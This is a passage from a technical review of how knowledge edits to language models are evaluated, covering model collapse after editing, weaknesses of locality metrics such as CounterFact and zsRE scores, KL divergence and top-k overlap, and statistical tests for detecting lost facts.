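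Edits to layer 25 raised this perplexity from 7.6 to 9,830, and edits to layer 30 raised it to 1,444. The models could no longer write a meaningful sentence, but they still did well on CommonsenseQA. With edits to layer 30, accuracy dropped to zero after 14 edits, then recovered to about 45% after 50, close to the unedited model's 49.6%.

The scoring method explains this result. Lin and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt and scored only the first token of the model's answer. After 14 edits, the first token was no longer one of the letters A to E. After 20, it was one of those letters again, and often the right one, even though the text after it was nonsense. They suggest that the edits had not damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In a separate analysis of how information flowed between tokens, they found little change after edits to the latest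 layers.

This doesn't directly contradict Yang and colleagues' result, because the perplexity here measures something different. A separate model, Vicuna-7b, scored the first 20 tokens of what the edited model wrote. Nobody measured how well the edited models predicted ordinary text. A model that can't write a coherent sentence would probably do badly at that too, and if so, its perplexity on ordinary text would have revealed damage that the benchmark missed.

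In the same experiment, the perplexity of the answers after 100 edits to layer 5 looked fairly good at 14, but CommonsenseQA accuracy was 19%, slightly below chance. Repetition could explain the mismatch. Lin and colleagues multiplied the perplexity of repetitive answers by a penalty, but the penalty never exceeds $e$, or about 2.7, so an answer that loops and has a perplexity of 1.4 would still score below 4.

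Whether perplexity predicts task performance therefore depends on how the task is scored. After ten MEND edits, the model's MMLU accuracy had dropped only from 46.8% to 46.5%, but its score on MBPP, a programming test, had fallen from 18.2% to zero. For MMLU, Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to four complete answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. When they widened the radius within which GRACE applies its edits, MMLU stayed at 46.2% while MBPP again fell to zero. A retention test that uses only multiple-choice questions can easily miss the loss of a model's ability to write.

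### Early results on general benchmarks

Two papers from January 2024 showed that editing can damage general abilities. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editors on three models, using eight tasks that included arithmetic, summarisation and dialogue. Scores fluctuated but fell overall as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, an editor that adjusts individual neurons linked to a fact, reduced scores on every task to nearly zero.

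Gu and colleagues blamed the harm on the size of the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2-XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This preserved over 94% of editing performance and reduced the harm on most tasks, but they left open whether it would still work after more edits.

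*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* followed longer sequences and tested the model on four GLUE tasks about every ten edits. Under ROME, GPT-J's scores declined slowly and then dropped suddenly, between 100 and 1,000 edits in. A single edit caused each drop, and that edit still broke the model when the researchers applied it first, to an unedited copy. They called these "disabling edits". Under MEMIT, the model broke down after about 1,400 edits. The edit at the breaking point did no such harm when applied first, so the damage must have built up over the sequence.

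### Why one ROME edit could break a model

Researchers soon traced the disabling edits to an inconsistency in ROME's code. ROME computes its update to the weight matrix $W$ from the edited fact's key $k$ and new value $v$:

$$\Delta=\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

To make the edit work in different contexts, the key $k$ should be an average over several copies of the prompt, each preceded by different random text. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the published code used this averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others, including for the last $k$ in the denominator.

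When the same key is in both positions, the denominator is a kind of squared length, which is always positive and is small only if the key is small. If the two keys differ, the denominator can be close to zero even when both keys are large, and dividing by it then makes the update very large.

Yang, Sun and colleagues independently found the same error in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) and measured its effect on the HardCF edits. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. Using the averaged key throughout lowered the highest perplexity among the collapse cases from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model.

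Yang and colleagues also worked out why only a few edits triggered the error. In almost all the collapse cases for GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the very start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by". The model processes the first token without any earlier text, and its internal representation is very different from those of later tokens. Putting random text in front removes this difference, so the averaged key ends up far from the bare key. This would also explain why zsRE caused no collapses, since its prompts are mostly questions and rarely begin with the subject. Llama 2 and several newer models avoid the problem because their software adds a special token at the start of every input. When the researchers removed that token, those models collapsed as well. The 21 edits that broke Llama2-7b instead had subjects that end in a full stop (such as "Jr."), and the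 reason for that is still unknown.

The corrected code prevents the collapse, but on its own it leaves many of these edits ineffective. Only 5% of the hard edits to GPT-2-XL worked, because the model stores the new fact under the averaged key, while a user's prompt produces the bare one. Adding random text before the prompt at test time raised the success rate to 100%, but the rate on rephrased prompts was only 17%.

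Gupta and colleagues tested r-ROME, their corrected version of ROME, with 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits on GPT-J. The model no longer collapsed suddenly, and 98% of the edits were still in place at the end, compared with 62% for the original code. They acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declined gradually.

### Collapse in recent editors

Correcting ROME's code stopped single edits from disabling the model, but damage still accumulated over long sequences of edits. When Thede and colleagues applied real Wikidata changes to Llama-2-7b, accuracy on the updates collapsed within the first few hundred edits for ROME, the corrected ROME and MEMIT. WISE avoided this collapse, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had drifted back to about that of the unedited model. These scores measure accuracy on the new facts, so they don't directly show what happened to the model's other abilities.

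Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did measure those abilities in *SCAN*, using six benchmarks, including MMLU and arithmetic problems. After 2,000 sequential edits, accuracy was approaching zero with both MEMIT and RECT, which answers the question Gu and colleagues left open about RECT. SCAN's own editing method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction only when the active features in a prompt match those of a stored edit. With this method, the model kept its benchmark scores through 3,000 edits.

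Some papers also report long runs of edits without collapse from editors that do change the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that general abilities depend heavily on a matrix's dominant singular directions, the directions in which it amplifies its input most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and the disruption closely tracks the decline in performance. Their add-on, REVIVE, protects the dominant directions from each update, and they report that it substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trains the model to reason with new facts presented in stories. It reports no sharp collapse over five successive batches of edits and no loss on MMLU, although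 Anand's LoRA result shows how much an unchanged MMLU score can miss.

Editing may also damage specialised skills before general ones. According to *Moir* (2026), Chhetri and colleagues found in 2025 that editing models built for programming reduced the share of their code with valid syntax by up to 86 percentage points. Perplexity on ordinary prose might not reveal much of this damage.

Widely used editors still make models collapse after ordinary numbers of edits. In Anand's experiments, three of the five combinations of editor and model fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen, and both MEMIT and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral-7B. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and the usual locality scores looked normal. Anand used the published settings, except for estimating the statistics behind MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000. The smaller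 sample may have weakened their protection of other knowledge, but it can't fully explain the collapses, because MEMIT didn't collapse on Qwen with the same sample size and LoRA doesn't use these statistics.

The order of the edits also mattered. Anand ran AlphaEdit on Qwen three times with the same 1,000 facts in different orders. The runs ended with MMLU accuracy of 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%, and perplexity of 30.7, 1,766 and 15.3. Testing only the third order would have shown a moderate decline and missed the collapse in the other two.

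## Tests on neighbouring facts and on the whole output distribution

Edits often do the most damage to inputs that resemble the edit, but random text contains few of them. In the image classifiers of Sinitsin and colleagues, edits did the most harm to the edited image's own class. That class makes up a tenth of the test images, so if all of the 3.8-point average drawdown had fallen on it, its accuracy would have dropped by 38 points.

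Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SAKE*, tested whether edits to audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, harm neighbouring knowledge. An edit might make a model identify a frog's call as a dog's. They then checked whether the model still recognised other animals, real dogs, and unrelated features such as a speaker's emotion. Across eight editing methods and three models, most methods had trouble preserving other knowledge about the edited attribute (animal sounds, in this example).

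### How CounterFact and zsRE score locality

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact's locality test from close neighbours of each edit. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The neighbours are other people whose mother tongue really is French, and a typical test prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". If $o^c$ is the correct answer (French), $o^*$ the edit's answer (English) and $P_e$ the edited model's probability, the Neighborhood Score over a set $N$ of such prompts is

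$$\mathrm{NS}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathbf{1}\left[P_e(o^c\mid x)>P_e(o^*\mid x)\right].$$

The score compares only two answers. A model that now thinks Montesquieu spoke German still passes if it considers French more likely than English.

For zsRE, Meng and colleagues paired each edit with one unrelated question and measured the edited model's accuracy on it. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored only 24.2%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the edit did damage. The editing toolkit EasyEdit instead counts how many of the unedited model's predicted tokens the edited model also predicts, according to *KLOD* (2026).

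Papers call both measures locality, but the first tests whether the answer is right and the second tests whether it is unchanged. The two can give different results, just as accuracy and a count of changed answers can on an upstream test set.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested the accuracy scores on an unedited model. They put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another model judge whether its answers agreed with the reference answers. Only 33% did, and just 0.5% of those used the exact reference wording. For example, the model might write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

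Most papers avoid this problem by giving the model the correct earlier tokens and scoring each token separately. By that measure, Llama scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. The score barely depends on whether the model knows the fact, so it would hardly change if an edit destroyed that knowledge. Much of the score comes from easily guessed tokens, like "Johnson" after "Boris".

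CounterFact's comparison of two answers did better, but the unedited model still passed the test for 81.2% of the facts it couldn't recall, compared with 97.6% of those it could.

### A perfect locality score for a collapsed model

In their study of collapse, Yang and colleagues give two edits to GPT-2-XL for which locality and general performance point in opposite directions:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy (chance 50%) |
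|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.39 | 70.8% |
| Maker of Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 54.6% |
| Home of Vanderbilt University: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 70.8% |

The Motion edit had a perfect locality score even though it ruined the model. The Vanderbilt edit barely changed the model's perplexity or its accuracy on everyday physics questions, but it had the worst possible locality score.

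Yang and colleagues conclude that locality is a poor guide to a model's condition. They blame the small number of test questions and the simplicity of completing only a few tokens. The Motion case supports them, since a badly damaged model can still complete one easy sentence correctly.

The Vanderbilt case is less clear. If the locality question was about another institution in Nashville, as CounterFact's neighbours would be, the edit may have made the model place that institution in Toronto too. That would be a genuine side effect, but a test of everyday physics or of perplexity on general text would be unlikely to detect it, because a model can lose one fact close to the edit and still do well on both.

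### Mentioning the edit before the question

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, describe another side effect. After they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, mentioning the Louvre could make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts". CounterFact's neighbouring prompts can easily miss this effect because they don't mention the edited subject.

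The CounterFact+ benchmark states the edited fact before each neighbouring prompt. The Montesquieu test becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". This reasonably imitates ordinary use, because people often ask about several related things in one conversation.

They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. These are the Neighborhood Scores for GPT-J, where the fine-tuning method changes one layer and limits how far each weight can move:

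| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, probably because having "English" in the prompt makes any language model more likely to output "English" again. The editors should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same prompts. On CounterFact, all three score within 0.04 of the unedited model. On CounterFact+, the gap is 0.09 for fine-tuning, 0.23 for MEMIT and 0.30 for ROME. ROME's gap was larger on GPT-2 XL, where it scored 0.14 and the unedited model scored 0.52.

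MEMIT ranks first on the original test, while constrained fine-tuning ranks first on the new one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues point out that constrained fine-tuning does worse on rephrased prompts. This may partly explain why it looks safer, since an edit that hardly applies beyond its exact wording is less likely to change other answers.

### KL divergence

The Neighborhood Score also ignores every token except the two candidate answers. In the Louvre example, the edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". To include such changes, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the unedited model's next-token distribution $P_0$ and the edited model's distribution $P_e$:

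$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_e)=\sum_{w}P_0(w)\log\frac{P_0(w)}{P_e(w)}.$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. Take a model with only three possible next tokens, and ask it for the city of the Eiffel Tower before and after an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome:

| | Paris | Lyon | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The top answer is still Paris, so accuracy, the Neighborhood Score and EasyEdit's locality score all show no damage. But a user who samples answers from the model will now get "Rome" four times as often. The KL divergence does register the shift:

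$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.45}+0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.15}+0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.40}\approx 0.23.$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the result to 0.31, because the weights then come from the edited model, which assigns more probability to Rome. The usual order is most sensitive to tokens that the original model favoured losing probability. It is less sensitive to an unlikely token becoming prominent, as happens with a loud fact.

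On CounterFact+, KL divergence has an advantage over the Neighborhood Score. The edited and original models receive the same prompt, which starts with the edit, so the baseline already includes the ordinary tendency to repeat "English". Adding the edit to the prompt raised the divergence for GPT-J about fivefold with ROME and elevenfold with MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold with constrained fine-tuning. These results support the Neighborhood Score's ranking of the methods.

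The absolute values in the paper are probably on the wrong scale. For ROME on GPT-J, the divergence on CounterFact+ is 0.000018. On the same prompts, the average lead of the correct token over the edit's token went from 0.11 in the unedited model to −0.12 after the edit. For that lead to shift by 0.23, the token probabilities must change by at least 0.23 in total, and Pinsker's inequality then gives a minimum for the average divergence:

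$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ \geq\ \tfrac12\Big(\sum_w|P_0(w)-P_e(w)|\Big)^2\ \geq\ \tfrac12(0.23)^2\approx 0.026.$$

This is more than a thousand times the published value. The code may have averaged over GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing, in which case the true divergence would be about 0.9. Such an error would not affect comparisons between editors on the same model, but the values could not be compared with those in other papers.

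### Top-k overlap

A KL divergence of 0.23 is hard to interpret on its own. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore add a measure on a percentage scale. Let $S_k(f,q)$ be the $k$ tokens that model $f$ considers most likely to follow question $q$. The overlap between the original model $f_0$ and the edited model $f_e$ is

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_k(q)=\frac{|S_k(f_0,q)\cap S_k(f_e,q)|}{k}.$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, the top-1 overlap is 100% because Paris stays first. The top-2 overlap is 50% because the pair changes from Paris and Lyon to Paris and Rome. But a larger $k$ is not always stricter. If the edit had only swapped the top two cities, the top-1 overlap would be 0% and the top-2 overlap would be 100%.

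To test these measures, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. They varied $\lambda$, a setting that controls how strongly MEMIT protects other stored facts:

| Protection ($\lambda$) | Correct answer beats edit's answer, % | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap, % | Top-10 overlap, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
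| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

At the usual setting, the edited model scores only 1.6 points lower than the unedited model on CounterFact's own metric, but its most likely next token differs from the unedited model's on almost a quarter of the questions.

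The older scores can even improve while the model changes drastically. After 2,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the usual setting, token accuracy on the locality questions rose from 38.6% to 45.8%, but the top-1 overlap was 13.2%. When Llama was edited with RLEdit, which trains a helper network to make the changes, token accuracy was 36.7%, close to the unedited model's 38.6%, but the top-1 overlap was under 2%.

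Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editors on both datasets and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. $\tau$ was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.75 for KL divergence. For the older scores, $\tau$ was −0.09 when they paired CounterFact's comparison of two answers with zsRE's token accuracy, and 0.28 for exact matches. An editor that looks safe by the older scores on one dataset may therefore look unsafe on the other.

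Their other argument is weaker. They take the new measures to be valid because they followed the strength of MEMIT's protection perfectly. But the protection works by limiting how far an edit moves the model's internal values for other facts, so any good measure of change should follow it, whether or not the changes were harmful. CounterFact's score also put the settings in nearly the right order on Llama ($\tau=0.87$) and in exactly the right order on Qwen. Its main fault on Llama was that it differed little between settings.

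Some of the measured change may be stylistic. Llama gave the exact reference answer 0.2% of the time before the zsRE edits and about 5% of the time after MEMIT applied them. The edits probably taught it to answer with a bare name instead of a full sentence. If its first token changes from "The" to "Hugo", top-1 overlap counts this as a failure even when both answers name the same actor.

Both measures also cover only the token right after the question. An edit that changed "Boris Johnson" to "Boris Yeltsin" could pass, since the two answers begin with the same word. When Sinitsin and colleagues trained a translation model to take edits well in 2020, they calculated the KL divergence at every token of the translation and averaged the results. Applying the same calculation to a whole answer would include the surname.

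### How the test procedure changes the scores

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual way of testing edited models with one closer to real use. The two procedures differ in four respects:

| | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | An instruction, then the question |
| Earlier tokens of the answer | Supplied from the correct answer | Written by the model |
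| Where the answer ends | At the length of the correct answer | At a natural stopping point |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | A judgement by GPT-4o-mini |

They built a dataset, QAEdit, from questions in NQ and two other collections, and tested six editors on three models. For single edits, average success on the edited question was 96% under the usual test and 39% under the realistic one.

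The scores for unrelated questions also changed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on QAEdit, as a percentage:

| Editor | One edit: usual | One edit: realistic | 1,000 edits: usual | 1,000 edits: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91.7 | 61.0 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME (corrected) | 98.2 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.4 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

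The realistic locality score presumably compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, since GRACE could hardly score 100% if the judge compared its answers with the correct ones. If so, a single fine-tuning edit changed the model's answers to more than a third of unrelated questions, compared with about one in twelve by the usual test. After 1,000 edits, WISE goes from keeping most unrelated answers to losing nearly all of them.

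To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time for the edited questions. When the prompt included an instruction, letting the model finish its answer lowered ROME's success from 78% to 56% and WISE's from 48% to 11%. The extra text often contained repetition or errors, such as a statement that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The judge had instructions to mark repeated answers as incorrect, so part of the fall reflects repetition rather than wrong facts. Yang and colleagues did not run a similar breakdown for the unrelated questions, so it isn't clear which change lowered the locality scores.

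The realistic test can also give higher scores than the usual one. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, WISE's locality was 62% under the usual test and 91% under the realistic one, possibly because a judge accepts reworded answers that a token-by-token comparison rejects.

WISE's scores also depend heavily on the edits. On the same model, its locality after 1,000 zsRE edits was 100% under both procedures, far above its scores on QAEdit, even though QAEdit takes its unrelated questions from zsRE's set. The difference may arise because QAEdit's edits resemble those questions more closely. In the original WISE experiments, zsRE's unrelated questions came from NQ, which also supplied some of QAEdit's edits. WISE may therefore treat some of QAEdit's unrelated questions as edits.

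### When an unchanged answer is wrong

Some related facts should change after an edit, but these locality scores all either penalise change or don't require it. If an edit makes an audio model hear a frog as a dog, its answer about what the animal eats should change from insects to a mixed diet. Yang, Piao and colleagues score such consequences separately, as "portability". They leave out questions whose answer is the same for both animals, such as questions about tails when the edit turns a dog into a cat.

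Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measure both kinds of error around the same edit. They sort nearby facts into a set $C$ that should change and a set $S$ that should not. If $y^*(x)$ is the new correct answer to question $x$ and $y(x)$ the old one, the positive and negative ripple rates are

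$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{1}\left[f_e(x)=y^*(x)\right],$$

$$\mathrm{NRR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[f_0(x)=y(x)\ \text{and}\ f_e(x)\neq y(x)\right].$$

A good editor has a high positive rate and a low negative rate. The negative rate counts only answers that went from right to wrong, so it excludes errors the model already made before the edit. An editor that does nothing has a negative rate of zero, so the positive rate is needed to detect it.

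They calculated both rates for five editors on GPT-J, using the ripple-effect test set of Cohen and colleagues:

| Editor | Related facts correctly updated (PRR), % | Facts wrongly lost (NRR), % |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

ROME and MEMIT lost about two-thirds of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. The loss among facts GPT-J knew before the edit is even higher if the set includes facts it never knew. In the Mirage experiments, a single edit with either method left unchanged around nine in ten of Llama-3-8B's answers to unrelated questions, even under the realistic test. The models and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but the size of the gap suggests that a single edit does most of its harm to facts close to its target.

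Huang and colleagues also found that more facts were lost when their internal keys were closer to the edit's key, as Hu and colleagues' interference formula would predict. Closer keys also went with more correct updates, but the positive rate fell when the keys were very close and the related facts needed different new answers. These are correlations across existing facts, so they don't prove that closeness is the cause.

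AlphaEdit updated more related facts than ROME or MEMIT but also lost more of the other facts. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to identify what an edit implies, did best on both measures, so a method can update more related facts without losing more of the others.

KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap can't by themselves distinguish intended changes from damage. After an edit that updates who is prime minister, a large shift in the answer to "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" is a success, but the same shift in the answer to a question about who was prime minister in 2017 is damage. Evaluators have to decide which answers should change before they can use either measure to test for harm.

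## Sample size, rare failures and the choice of test items

Evaluators can test only a sample of the answers that an edit should leave unchanged. The conclusions they can draw depend on the sample's size, how they chose it, and whether they compare the original and edited models question by question.

### The margin of error on a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. The score then estimates the model's accuracy on that whole population. If the model gets a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is

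$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 72%, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points. If researchers test the unedited model on one sample of 1,000 questions and the edited model on another, both scores contain sampling error, and the margin on the difference grows to 3.9 points. A fall from 72% to 70% could then be due to chance.

The formula also assumes the questions are independent, but a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. The biography sentences in the GRACE experiment have the same problem, because they come from at most 238 biographies.

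### Comparing the same questions before and after

Testing both models on the same questions removes much of this error, because the questions on which they agree cancel out. Let $b$ be the number of questions that go from right to wrong (losses) and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right (gains). Accuracy falls by $(b-c)/n$, with a 95% margin of

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

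If 60 of 1,000 questions change, the margin is about 1.5 points.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. If an edit does no net harm, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of at least $b$ losses is then

$$p=\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\,2^{-(b+c)}.$$

With 40 losses and 20 gains, $p$ is 0.007, so a two-point fall that looked like noise in the unpaired comparison is now fairly strong evidence of harm. A split of 37 losses and 23 gains would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

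Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this one-sided test to look for harm from quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. On about 25,000 questions, one quantized version of Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.79 points below the original ($p = 0.00002$). They also reran the original model without changing anything, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The cause is rounding error, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers and can change an answer when the model's options are nearly tied. On 1,000 questions, 13 to 28 changes may therefore have nothing to do with an edit.

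McNemar's test measures only net harm, so it can't detect losses offset by an equal number of gains. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call changes in either direction "flips" and recommend reporting their number. Kübler and colleagues object that the number of flips is a poor warning sign. Two quantized versions of the same Llama model had similar flip rates (8.7% and 9.0%), but only one had become less accurate.

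*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts losses and gains separately, because learning about one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. This suits model editing better than a net count, since an edit is supposed to leave all other knowledge alone. The number of losses still has to be compared with the number from a rerun of the unedited model. If the edited model loses 30 answers and the rerun loses seven, the edit has almost certainly had an effect, however many answers the edited model gains.

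### Failing to find harm

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that an edit is safe, because a small enough test would never find anything. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends choosing in advance the largest difference $m$ that would be acceptable. The edited model passes if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. If a share $d$ of answers changes but the true accuracy stays the same, an 80% chance of passing requires about

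$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^{2}d$$

questions. With 6% of answers changing, that is about 930 questions for a limit of two points, but 3,700 for a limit of one point. A set of 1,000 is therefore about the right size to rule out a two-point change and too small to rule out one point.

Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between quantized models and their originals. In 145 of them the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right. These models were compressed rather than edited, but an edit can also change which questions a model gets right without changing its score.

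### No failures in 1,000 questions

If an edited model keeps all of its 1,000 tested answers, the test still can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%. With a true failure rate of $r$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-r)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.003. For a model that stores a million facts, that rate would mean 3,000 lost facts. Lowering this upper limit to 100 facts would take about 30,000 questions without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 questions raises the limit to about 0.47%, or 4,700 facts.

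Answers that change from run to run would make this calculation inaccurate. Researchers can reduce this error by asking each lost question several more times and counting only those the model keeps getting wrong.

The limit also holds only if the questions are a random sample of the million facts. Suppose an edit about the prime minister destroys 2,000 facts about British politics and nothing else. A random sample of 1,000 facts would miss all of them about 13% of the time, while a test set about film and sport would always miss them, however large it was.

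Nobody has a list of all the facts in a model, so test questions come from sources such as search queries, which favour well-known facts. Thede and colleagues tested five models and found lower accuracy on facts about things that appear less often in training text. If facts that a model knows less well are also easier to destroy, tests on well-known facts will underestimate the damage.

A fact's fragility depends on more than its popularity. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) compares the facts that survive random damage to a model with those that survive compression. The rank correlations were between 0.51 and 0.63 for three compression methods, even after controlling for how common the answer was and how clearly the intact model preferred it. Edits are less random than this kind of damage, so they may not destroy the same facts. Still,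 it would be sensible to sample questions separately by topic and by rarity, and to report each group's losses.

Pooling the groups can hide damage to one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore also use a "max drop" test, which takes the group with the largest fall relative to its noise and simulates how often chance would produce a fall that large in any group. For one quantized Llama model, the pooled test gave $p = 0.21$ and the max drop test gave $p = 0.014$.

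### Averages over edits

The margins so far describe one edited model, but a claim about an editing method also depends on which edits the researchers tried. Suppose they make 10,000 separate edits, each to a fresh copy of a model with 72% accuracy. If 30 of the edits reduce accuracy to zero and the rest leave it unchanged, the average is still 71.8%. Adding test questions would make that average more precise, but it would not reveal the 30 models with zero accuracy.

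The zero-failure calculation also applies to edits. Yang and colleagues made 21,919 ROME edits to Llama2-7b, and only 21 caused a collapse. A random sample of 1,000 of those edits would have had a 38% chance of including no collapses, and a random sample of 100 would have had a 91% chance. A study of separate edits should therefore report the mean, the worst result, and the number of edits that exceed a set level of damage.

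With sequential editing, the sample size is the number of independent streams. Huang and colleagues averaged their retain rates over 20 streams. If one stream had ended at 0.65 and the other 19 at 1.00, the average would still have been 0.98. Results can vary widely even when every stream contains the same edits. Anand applied 1,000 cautious LoRA edits to Mistral-7B in three different orders, then measured how much the model's error increased on the correct answers it had been most confident in. The increase ranged from 0.047 to 0.149. Anand did not report an average because three streams are too few to estimate something so variable.

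### Testing only what the model first got right

Choosing questions because the model answered them correctly introduces a bias. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the other 400, getting 100 of them right. The researchers keep the 700 that it answered correctly. If the model guesses again on a retest, it will get the same 600 right but only about 25 of the 100 it had guessed correctly. Its score falls from 100% to about 89%, although it has lost no knowledge. On the full set, its accuracy is still about 70%, because it also gets about 75 of the 300 discarded questions right.

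The same bias affects the negative flip rate, which Sheng and Lu (2026) define in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. In this example, the rate would be 10.7%. Sheng and Lu always take the model's most probable token, which makes its guesses repeatable, but a slight change to the weights can still change a guess when the top two tokens are almost equally probable.

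In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Of the 187 analysed questions that Llama 3 got right at least eight times, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Of the 454 that Llama 3 got right at most twice, Llama 3.1 did better on 163 and worse on none. Some of these changes reflect real differences between the models. The share that became worse is also inflated, because Cacioli excluded questions that both models got right all ten times. But we would expect this pattern if chance had raised some of Llama 3's scores and lowered others.

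A single run missed 179 of the 425 questions that changed reliably, and 83 of the 329 changes it showed were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for a reliability of 0.90.

Harmon and colleagues correct for luck by estimating the share of questions that the model first got right by guessing, multiplying it by the later error rate, and subtracting the result from the losses. In the example above, this removes $0.1\times0.3=3\%$ of the 1,000 questions, but the losses of lucky guesses come to 7.5%. The correction is too small here because the model's later errors fall mostly on the questions it doesn't know, which are also the ones it had guessed.

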